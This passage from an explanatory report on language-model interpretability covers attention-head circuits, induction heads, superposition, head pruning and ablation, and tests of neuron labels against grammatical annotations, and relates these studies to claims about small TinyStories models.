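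Each head therefore amounts to two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key (QK) circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score with which each token attends to every other token. The output-value (OV) circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives how much each token, when attended to, raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. An attention map reflects only the first table. Understanding what Eldan and Li's "park" head does would also require the second, to show whether attending to "park" promotes "park" again, promotes related words or has some other effect.

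Combining the two tables gives what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier word A and the current word B change the probability that C comes next. The "banana" head would fit the pattern "banana … the banana". Such copying was common in the models they studied. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly raised the probability of the words they attended to, and only a few heads attended mainly by position.

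Skip-trigrams also have a characteristic flaw, because the first table links only A to B and the second links only A to C. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The same limitation would explain why the "banana" head in Eldan and Li's model attends to "banana" even from "the" in "go to the park", because the word-word score at "the" is the same whether the previous word is "to" or "eat".

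Each weight depends on more than the two words, however, because the softmax divides a fixed total among all earlier tokens. If "park", with a score of 5, replaces one of the tokens that scored 0 in the earlier example, the share of "banana" falls from 87% to 12%, although its own score is still 3. A head can therefore respond to combinations of words in ways that don't show up in any single entry of its tables.

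Even a complete set of tables is a long explanation, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. They understand the method, but nobody can keep all the contents in mind. With the 10,000 tokens that Eldan and Li kept, each table would have 100 million entries. The tables would be smaller only because the vocabulary is smaller, so a much wider model with the same vocabulary would have tables of the same size.

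### Why induction heads need two layers

Suppose a story introduces "Captain Whiskers" and later reaches the word "Captain" again. A reader would expect "Whiskers" next, even if the name is new. A one-layer model has no general way to make this prediction, because the key at "Whiskers" contains only that word and its position, not the fact that "Captain" came before it.

Two layers can solve the problem in two steps:

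1. At "Whiskers", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "the word before me was Captain" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Captain", a head in the second layer has a query that matches this information. It attends to "Whiskers" and raises the probability of that word.

Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. They found several in a two-layer model and tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help. The heads still attended to the right places. A later correction to one diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to several recent tokens, so the mechanism was somewhat more complicated than these two steps.

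Eldan and Li's one-layer model can't contain induction heads, which is consistent with its failure on every prompt that required keeping track of names and objects. Induction heads may also explain some of the improvement in instruction-following that came with a second layer, but adding that layer also doubled the number of neurons.

Depth also makes attention maps less informative. The map for the first-layer head in this example shows that it attends to the previous token, but not that it helps complete names many sentences later. Adding layers also quickly increases the number of pairs of heads in different layers that could work together. With 12 heads per layer, a one-layer model has no such pairs, a two-layer model has 144 and an eight-layer model has 4,032. Most of these pairs may not matter, but a researcher has to find out which ones do. The theory therefore gives good reason to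 expect clearer heads in shallow models, but no reason to expect them in deep, narrow ones such as the model in which Eldan and Li studied neurons.

### What neurons add

Neurons can combine conditions that a single head has to treat separately. For example, a neuron could receive an input of 1 if the current word is "the", another 1 from a local head if the previous word was "to", and a constant of −1.5. If σ sets negative inputs to zero, the neuron's activation is 0.5 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If its output raises "park" and lowers "banana", it corrects the mistake that the "banana" head would otherwise cause. Nobody has checked whether Eldan and Li's model contains such a neuron.

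In a one-layer model, researchers can use the weights to work out both what activates a neuron and how it affects the next-token scores. The neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the current word and from the words each head attends to, and its effect on the scores is a fixed list of numbers. A neuron in layer 7 of 8 is much harder to trace, because its input has already passed through six layers of other neurons. Elhage and colleagues left neurons out of their main analysis because they had had little success interpreting them. They call this omission a major weakness, since neurons account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

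### Why a feature might get a neuron to itself

Nothing in the architecture encourages features in the residual stream to align with individual coordinates. If all its vectors were rotated and the matrices that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match, the model would behave identically. The middle layer of an MLP is different because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* says such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to align with neurons.

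A case with two neurons and two features shows why σ encourages features to align with neurons. Suppose σ sets negative values to zero. If each feature has its own neuron, the activations are (1, 0) for the first feature, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for both, and later layers can easily distinguish them. If the features are instead rotated by 45 degrees, the first points along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71). The second feature alone becomes (0.71, 0), because σ removes the negative part. Both together give (1.41, 0), but so does the second feature alone at double strength, so later layers can't distinguish these two cases as they could when each feature had its own neuron.

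Superposition works in the opposite direction because most features are rare. Suppose a network has one dimension for two independent features, each present in 1% of inputs. If it represents only one of them, it misses the other feature in 1% of inputs. If it represents one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, it fails only when both occur, which happens in 0.01% of inputs, a hundredth as often.

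*Toy Models of Superposition* reports this effect in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a list of artificial features. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

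### Fewer neurons with the same features means more overlap

The same work measures the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature *i*, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a share of 1/2. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this quantity capacity and points out that the total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In its account, features end up sharing only if a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for each of them.

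This limit allows a rough comparison of the two models whose neurons Eldan and Li examined. Each layer has 256 neurons in the TinyStories model and 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. If each layer had to represent 10,000 features (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), the average feature's share could be at most 0.64 of a neuron in GPT-2 XL and 0.026 in the small model. To match GPT-2 XL, the small model would have to represent 400 features, one twenty-fifth as many.

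Children's stories might well require that many fewer features than web pages, but then the neurons would be clearer because the data is simpler. Shrinking the network alone would have made them less clear. Simple data is evidently not enough by itself to make neurons clear, since the larger TinyStories model that Anders studied still spread most of the features examined over many neurons.

Eldan's argument that a small network has "no choice" but to give each neuron a meaningful task therefore holds only if the network has at least about as many neurons as useful features.

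A very small network may also drop features instead of packing them more tightly. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained toy networks of different widths on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. Below a critical width, the features split into a group that the network represented well and a group that it ignored almost completely. Above that width, the network represented all of them. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to

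Ē × ln(n / Ē)

where *n* is the number of features and Ē the average number active at once. For this experiment the expression comes to about 265, though the true threshold also depends on a constant factor.

The number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width. Above that width, narrower networks had to fit the same features into fewer dimensions, as the capacity argument predicts. Networks below it represented fewer features as they narrowed, and packed them somewhat less densely. This is the only case in which small size by itself might make neurons clearer, though the networks always represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues also show that when features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between two directions is at least about one divided by the width. This bound is 1/64 for the small TinyStories model and 1/1,600 for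 GPT-2 XL, so features would interfere more on average in the small model.

If a small model drops features, it should lose the rare ones first. Both Guo and colleagues and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy networks represent frequent features better. In children's stories, the frequent features would include pronouns, past-tense verbs and the introduction of a named character, which are similar to the roles Eldan and Li assigned to their neurons. These features are also easy to recognise in a few sentences. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* also found that changing the weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, changes how much superposition occurs at a given size, which complicates any comparison between models.

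For models trained on the same text, the theory gives three predictions, depending on how many features the text contains. If a model is wide enough to represent all of them, widening it should make its neurons clearer. If it is too narrow, widening it could pack features slightly more densely. If the supply of features is practically unlimited, width should make little difference, because *Toy Models of Superposition* found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. All three predictions come from networks that reconstruct artificial, mostly independent features in a single step, whereas a language model also has to compute with its features over several layers.

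## Measuring and removing attention heads

Only measurement can show whether the heads of a trained model are local, semantic or mixed. Eldan and Li borrowed 2019 methods from two teams. Those teams measured heads over many sentences instead of one paragraph, and one team also removed heads to see which ones mattered.

### Comparing heads with parsed sentences

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through it and recorded every attention weight.

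Some heads were clearly local. Four of the 144 put more than half of their attention on the previous token, on average, and five put more than half on the next one. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, attended so broadly that no word received more than about a tenth of the total. Such a head outputs roughly an average over the whole passage, so it fits neither of Eldan and Li's two groups.

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention went to a marker that separates passages. The marker usually appears twice in 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give it only 1/64. Clark and colleagues think heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply, since softmax weights must sum to one and the attention has to go somewhere. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the marker. From layer 5 upwards, small changes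 in the marker's weight also had little effect on BERT's predictions. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that miss the relevant token have to attend to irrelevant ones, which adds noise. A variant of softmax that lets the weights sum to less than one reduced this noise.

To look for grammatical roles, Clark and colleagues used Wall Street Journal articles with labelled links between words, such as the link from a direct object to its verb. They treated the word that received the most attention from a head as that head's prediction of the linked word. They compared each head's predictions with those of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

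| Link | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner (such as "the") and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Particle and verb (as in "give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |

A purely local head could get 91.4% of verb particles right without responding to grammar. Distance explains nearly all of the result for nouns that modify nouns, but it can't explain the result for direct objects.

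No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best one identified 34.5% of all grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for always guessing that a word links to the next one. A classifier that combined the attention weights of all 144 heads with information about the words reached 77%. Much of what BERT encodes about grammar is therefore spread across heads.

Another head linked repeated mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a system of hand-written rules. Of the heads in the study, this most resembles the TinyStories head that attends to "Tom" and "Lucy".

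Some of these roles can't carry over to a TinyStories model, which can attend only to earlier tokens. In BERT, some heads attend from "the" forward to its noun, which is impossible in a TinyStories model because the noun comes later. Heads that attend from a direct object back to its verb could carry over.

### Numerical criteria for a role

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. It concentrated on the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence. The encoder has six layers of eight heads each. The blocks of the whole model contain about 44 million parameters, so it is small by this report's standard.

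After looking at the heads that contributed most to the model's output, Voita and colleagues defined three roles.

| Role | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Positional | The head's largest weight falls on one particular relative position at least 90% of the time |
| Syntactic | The largest weight falls on a word in a given grammatical relation, with accuracy at least 10% higher than always choosing the most common relative position for that relation |
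| Rare-word | The largest weight falls on the least frequent tokens in the sentence (no numerical threshold) |

The four relations tested were subject, direct object, adjectival modifier and adverbial modifier, with labels from an automatic parser. All the positional heads attended to an immediately neighbouring token, and their largest attention weight averaged more than 0.8.

The 90% criterion is looser than it looks, because it counts only which token gets the most attention. A head that gave 40% of its attention to the previous token and 6% to each of ten others would pass, but it would fail a test that required more than half of the attention to fall on one position. The number of local heads in a model therefore depends on the definition, and Eldan and Li give no threshold for theirs.

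Every model had one rare-word head, which counts as semantic and was always in the first layer. In the model trained on film and television subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. Both figures exclude sentences made up entirely of very common tokens.

Training data affected how well heads matched grammatical relations. When Voita and colleagues trained an English–Russian model on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, its best head found a verb's subject 45% of the time, against 35% for the positional rule. In a model of the same design trained on subtitles, the best head reached 77%, against 45% for the rule. They suggest that translating subtitles requires more attention to the subject because "I" and "you" are common in dialogue, whereas 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person. The subtitle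 model also had more than twice as many training sentences. Even so, heads of the same design can look much clearer after training on different text, which is a reason not to attribute the clear heads in TinyStories to small size.

### Pruning heads with gates

Many of the 48 encoder heads had no role that Voita and colleagues could identify. Such heads might be redundant, or they might do something important that is hard to describe. To find out, the team multiplied the output of each head *h* by a gate gₕ, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates:

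L = L_translation + λ Σₕ P(gₕ ≠ 0)

L_translation is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets the penalty for each open gate. Training works by small adjustments, so it can't directly minimise a count of open gates, which changes in whole steps. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0, exactly 1 or in between. Training can adjust these probabilities gradually. By the end, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed, and a higher λ closed more of them. They kept the decoder, which generates the translation, fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

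With WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score by only 0.15 points, from about 30. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. With subtitle data, removing all but four encoder heads lowered the score by 0.25 points.

Heads with identifiable roles were removed last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every role the team had defined. With fewer, some heads took on additional roles, and positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. This is evidence against the idea that having few heads makes each one simpler, although Li may be right that a large model can spread one job over five heads.

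A pruned model differs from one that was small from the start. When Voita and colleagues pruned attention throughout the model, leaving 58 of 144 heads, its score fell by 0.24 BLEU. A new model trained with the same 58 heads scored 0.65 BLEU below the full one. They concluded that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them from the start. The clear roles that survive pruning are therefore weak evidence about what a model with 16 heads will learn.

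### Why removing one head often changes nothing

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from two trained models without retraining them afterwards. One was a larger translation model with 16 heads per layer, and the other was BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another.

Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. The largest drop was 0.53 BLEU. At a significance threshold of 1%, about one of the 96 tests would come out significant by chance. Most layers also worked with only their best head. The main exception was the decoder's last layer of attention to the English sentence, where keeping one head lowered the score by more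 than 13 BLEU.

Such results don't mean that most heads do nothing. If two heads both fetch the main character's name, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both would be serious. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that had the lowest importance score:

Iₕ = E |∂L / ∂ξₕ|

Here ξₕ multiplies the head's output, so setting it to 0 switches the head off. The score is the average absolute change in loss when ξₕ changes slightly. Taking the absolute value before averaging stops helpful and harmful effects on different texts from cancelling out. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable damage, but performance fell sharply when more were removed. Voita and colleagues could remove a much larger share, partly because they kept training the remaining heads, which could then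 adapt.

Some heads became more important than others as training progressed. In a smaller translation model, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed during the first two passes through the data, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, removing up to 40% of heads still left the model with at least 85% of its original score.

Small models can also have redundant heads. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a two-layer model in which two of the four heads had one role and the other two had another. In the mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, the number of heads needed was roughly the number of hidden features in the data, and any extra heads could be removed with little loss. This held for variants of softmax that let a head attend to almost nothing. If real models behave similarly, redundancy depends on how many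 heads a model has relative to what the text requires, and a small model trained on simple stories could have many more heads than it needs.

### Do attention weights show influence?

Eldan and Li inferred what heads do from where they attend. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state after each one. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these states to produce an answer.

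They first compared attention with two direct measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is altered slightly, and how much it changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the first measure averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, it was only about 0.1.

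Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They built another set that highlighted "was", and the network gave the same probability that the review was negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's.

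They then tested whether the weights contained useful information by giving them to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend differently. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words matter. In two of the news tasks, however, replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered the original network's score by less than 0.01, so attention can't explain much about its predictions on those tasks.

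Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers should not assume it is the one true explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to measure that. Clark and colleagues instead wanted to know what a model has learned, and thought a head that tracks direct objects was an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it.

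Jain and Wallace's results depend on the model's encoder. In a recurrent network, the state at "waste" also contains information from the words around it, so a model can attend to that state without using the word itself. When they used an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts. Eldan and Li's one-layer model resembles this case, because its heads read vectors that contain only a word and its position. Its attention maps are therefore easier to trust, though they still can't show whether a prediction depends on a head.

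Ablation directly tests how much a model depends on an attention head. Researchers can set the head's output to zero, or replace it with the head's average output or its output on another text, and then measure how much the loss rises. The average is often a better replacement than zero, because later parts of the model may rely on a constant contribution from the head. All three methods can understate a head's importance, because another head may do the same job.

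### How heads differentiate during training

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed the heads of a very small model throughout training. The model has two layers of eight heads each, a width of 256, about 3 million parameters and no neurons. They trained it on part of the Pile, a varied collection of text that includes web pages and computer code, so simple training text can't be the reason for any clear roles among the heads.

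Their main tool measures how precisely training has had to set a head's weights. Starting from the trained weights w*, they make small random changes to one head, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and calculate

λ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

where ℓ is the loss, E[ℓ(w)] its average over the changed weights, *n* the number of text samples, and β a setting that controls how strongly the procedure favours low loss. If many changes make no difference, λ is low and the head is simple in this sense. If almost any change does damage, λ is high. "Refined" means that the researchers can restrict the measurement to one head, or to one kind of text such as code.

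Wang and colleagues classified each head twice, once by where it attends and once by which predictions get worse when its output is replaced with its average. For each head, they took the 1,000 worst-affected tokens from a large sample and checked them against a list of patterns.

| Layer | Type | Number | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous-token | 2 | Attend to the token before |
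| 1 | Current-token | 1 | Attends to the token itself |
| 1 | Multigram | 5 | Help complete common phrases |
| 2 | Multigram | 6 | Help complete common phrases, including ones with gaps |
| 2 | Induction | 2 | Continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |

The λ curves of all the heads looked similar at first, then separated. An automatic clustering method grouped them much as the manual classification had. In the second layer, the induction heads and a head that closes brackets had low λ values, while heads that memorised many phrases had high ones.

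The model learned pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer phrases. Previous-token heads developed between roughly steps 6,500 and 8,500 of 50,000, before the induction heads. This order fits the two-step mechanism, since an induction head needs information from a previous-token head. The two induction heads developed several thousand steps apart, and the later one became more important for repeated punctuation and special characters, which are common in code.

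Several heads changed roles during training. At step 8,500, the heads that would become previous-token heads were still helping to complete common phrases. One first-layer head predicted "ago" after expressions such as "one year", but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead. A head's role can therefore depend on when researchers stop training.

Three more models trained from different random starting weights developed the same types of head, but not always in the same numbers. Two of the four models had two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two had one of each. Every model had one current-token head.

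This is better evidence than a single attention map, because it combines attention, ablation and repeated training runs. But only some of the roles are simple. Wang and colleagues put a head in the multigram group if it fitted none of the other types, and that group contains 11 of the 16 heads. One of the 11 clearly specializes in brackets and quotation marks, which account for 98% of its worst-affected tokens. Another has a role that can't be stated as one simple rule. It helps with "prevent … from", with "said" after a quotation and with phrases from news articles such as "Associated Press".

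### Heads with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% were polysemantic, meaning each had several unrelated roles.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of each layer's heads, before the matrix that mixes those outputs. Each feature it finds is a direction made up of one slice per head, so its share for head *k* is

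hᵢₖ = |dᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |dᵢⱼ|

where dᵢₖ is head *k*'s slice of feature *i*'s direction. If a feature's slices have lengths 6, 3 and 1 for three heads, the first head's share is 60%. For every head in GPT-2 Small, the researchers examined the ten features with the highest share.

In the first four layers, these features mostly concerned single tokens, pairs of tokens and other simple patterns. Heads in the middle layers had more abstract features, such as ones for families of related verbs. Across all layers, about 80% of the sampled features were interpretable, so a head's individual roles may be clear even when it has many.

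The 90% figure is a rough estimate. The ten features with the highest share are not necessarily the ones a head uses most, so a head with one common role and several rare ones could count as polysemantic. A head can also have a simple attention rule but a varied output. For example, a pure previous-token head passes on information about whatever word came before, which could produce many different features. Eldan and Li classified heads by where they attend, so a head they call local might be polysemantic by this measure.

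Some heads that seem redundant behave differently. GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and Kissane and colleagues found that some respond mainly when a long sequence repeats, while others also respond to short repeats. If a text contains "the red car stopped" and later "the red car", a head of the first kind attends to "stopped" because several words match, while one of the second kind would do so after "car" alone. Removing one of these heads might barely change the average loss but still matter in particular texts.

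At least one head in GPT-2 Small has one main role. *Copy Suppression* describes a head in the second-to-last layer that lowers the probability of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This behavior explains 76.9% of the head's effect on the model, measured across ordinary training text. That is a much stronger result than an attention map provides, and GPT-2 Small is larger than any model that Eldan and Li trained on stories.

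The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, describes HeadVis, a tool that plots attention heads by measures such as how strongly they act as induction heads. Heads at the extremes are often the interpretable ones, so researchers can easily find examples with the tool. But these examples are not typical, so finding them doesn't show how common interpretable heads are.

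GPT-2 Small can be roughly compared with the smaller model that Wang and colleagues studied, since both were trained on varied text. One team estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several roles. In the smaller model, ten of the 16 heads help complete assorted phrases, and many of those ten would probably count as polysemantic too. That would be a lower share, but the two teams used different methods, and the smaller model also has fewer layers and no neurons. The comparison gives little reason to think that small size alone limits each head to one role.

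None of these teams measured the heads in Eldan and Li's models, so their results support the split between local and semantic heads only by analogy. A direct test could apply the 90% criterion to all 16 heads, including the six Eldan and Li left unclassified, over thousands of stories. It could also remove heads one at a time and in groups.

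## Testing neurons against grammatical labels

Eldan and Li read the five or six sentences in which each neuron fired most strongly, then gave the neuron a name. Repeating this with other texts is one way to check the name. A stricter check uses text in which every word has a grammatical label, and counts how often the neuron fires on words that fit its name and how often it fires on words that don't.

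### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences from four text collections through BERT. For a random sample of neurons, they then read the ten sentences with the highest activations in a collection. Neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each of three collections:

| Text collection | What the top sentences have in common |
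|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | They open with a date and report an event |
| Online novels | Someone takes an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

Anyone who had read only the Quora questions would have had good reason to call it a song-title neuron.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that produced the highest activations. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are random mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern was therefore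 no evidence that a single neuron was a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of BERT's vectors, so the top sentences for any direction come from a different region in each collection. Sentences that lie close together in that space tend to be similar, so ten neighbouring sentences often share a topic whatever the neuron does. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

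The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the final vector that BERT computes for a marker at the start of each sentence. That vector is part of the residual stream, so these are not MLP neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) say that polysemantic coordinates are to be expected in the residual stream. MLP neurons should be less polysemantic. In one model with a billion parameters, they found that single MLP neurons detected particular phrases better than random mixtures of neurons from the same layer.

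### What 20 stories can hide

Changing the text collection is less of a problem for a TinyStories model than for BERT, because a description of a neuron that holds only in children's stories could still be a good one.

The six printed sentences are a small sample even for that narrow kind of text. A neuron that fires on 5% of tokens would fire about 400 times in 20 stories, so the sentences would show 1.5% of those cases. They also aren't independent evidence, because when many stories open with nearly the same words, the strongest activations can all come from nearly the same context.

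A control with random directions would take little work. One could take random mixtures of the 256 neurons in layer 7, print the sentences that activate each mixture most, and ask readers who don't know where the sentences came from to look for a role. Eldan and Li did not try this. If readers found roles for the mixtures as often as for the neurons, the roles would reflect how uniform the stories are.

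### Precision and recall for a verb neuron

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains 150 verbs, and a neuron fires on 120 tokens, 90 of which are verbs. There are then 90 true positives (TP), 30 false positives (FP), where the neuron fires on something else, and 60 false negatives (FN), verbs that it misses. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on verbs, and recall is the share of verbs on which it fires:

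precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 120 = 0.75

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 150 = 0.60

The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Simple accuracy would be a poor measure. This neuron's firing matches the label on 91% of the tokens, but a neuron that never fired would match it on 85%.

| Invented neuron | Verbs it fires on | Other tokens it fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
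|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect verb neuron | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Past-tense neuron | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Neuron that always fires | 150 | 850 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The top six examples for the first two neurons could be the same six past-tense verbs. Reading top-activating examples gives a rough estimate of precision at the highest activations but doesn't measure recall. Counting how often Eldan and Li's action neuron fires on present-tense verbs would help show whether it responds to tense.

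Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires on pictures of cats and dogs. Every picture that activates it shows a pet, but every one also shows an animal, so a test that looks only at those pictures gives both descriptions a perfect score. They checked 18 measures by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and seeing whether the score fell. Only five passed, including F1 and the correlation between a neuron's activations and the labels. (They use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron.)

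F1 depends on how common the feature is in the test data, because precision does. If a neuron fires on 80% of passive verbs and 5% of all other tokens, its precision is 0.80 when passive verbs make up a fifth of the sample, but only 0.25 when they make up 2%. Gurnee and colleagues used samples in which a fifth of the tokens had the grammatical feature, so precision for rare features would be lower in ordinary text than in their tests.

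### Sparse probes in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues studied the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. Their comparison therefore isn't affected by differences in training text, which could have distorted Eldan and Li's. Only Pythia 70M has fewer than 100 million parameters.

| Model | Layers | Width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 |
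| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 |

The researchers tested over 100 features in ten groups. Three groups concern grammar: 16 parts of speech, 29 dependencies (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object) and 22 word forms, such as past tense. The others include the language of a text, two-word phrases, capital letters, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

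For each feature, they trained sparse probes. A probe with *k* neurons predicts that a token has the feature if

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_k n_k + b > 0

where the n's are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. With *k* = 1, the probe is just one neuron and a threshold. A quick way to choose neurons is to take those whose average activation differs most between tokens with the feature and tokens without it. For the comparison across sizes, Gurnee and colleagues instead started with many neurons, repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and retrained the probe. They calculated F1 on text that they had not used for training.

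Averaged over models and features, one neuron chosen by the quick method had an F1 score of 0.83 and eight had 0.89, each in the best layer. One random neuron scored 0.57 and eight scored 0.76. A single neuron can therefore be quite informative about a feature, but an F1 of 0.6 for one neuron means very little, since a random neuron does almost as well.

When one neuron predicts a label badly but several together predict it well, the cause may be superposition, or the label may cover several narrower features that each have their own neuron. For example, the feature "athlete" could consist of separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on, each of them easy to interpret.

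### Neurons that almost match "verb" and "passive verb"

Pythia 6.9B has a neuron in layer 8 that fires on every passive verb in the test data, such as "eaten" in "the cake was eaten by the dog". Its precision is low because it also fires on prepositions next to these verbs, such as "by", and on past participles that modify a noun, as in "the cake eaten by the dog". These errors are closely related to passive verbs, so the neuron probably detects something broader than the label, rather than several unrelated things as a polysemantic neuron would.

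A neuron in layer 9 has the opposite problem with the label "verb", with high precision but low recall. It fires on most kinds of verb, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, verb forms used as adjectives, plural main verbs or some past participles. Both neurons follow recognisable rules, but neither rule matches a grammar-book category. Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model divides up language as people do.

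*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model handles subject–verb agreement when it completes phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". Many of the neurons involved respond to whether a noun is singular or plural, or to the verb form that should follow. But one has strong positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and strong negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns, a pattern that no simple grammatical label would cover.

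A neuron's description can be wrong even when its F1 score is very high. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings. The probe's negative examples were random tokens from the papers, and so few came from headings that the neuron's activations on them barely affected the score.

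Pythia 6.9B is more than four times the size of GPT-2 XL, in which Eldan and Li found no role for either neuron they examined. Neurons closely tied to grammar are therefore not limited to small models. However, searching all layers for the neurons that best match a label will find clearer examples than picking two arbitrarily.

### A small-model neuron that fires on unrelated phrases

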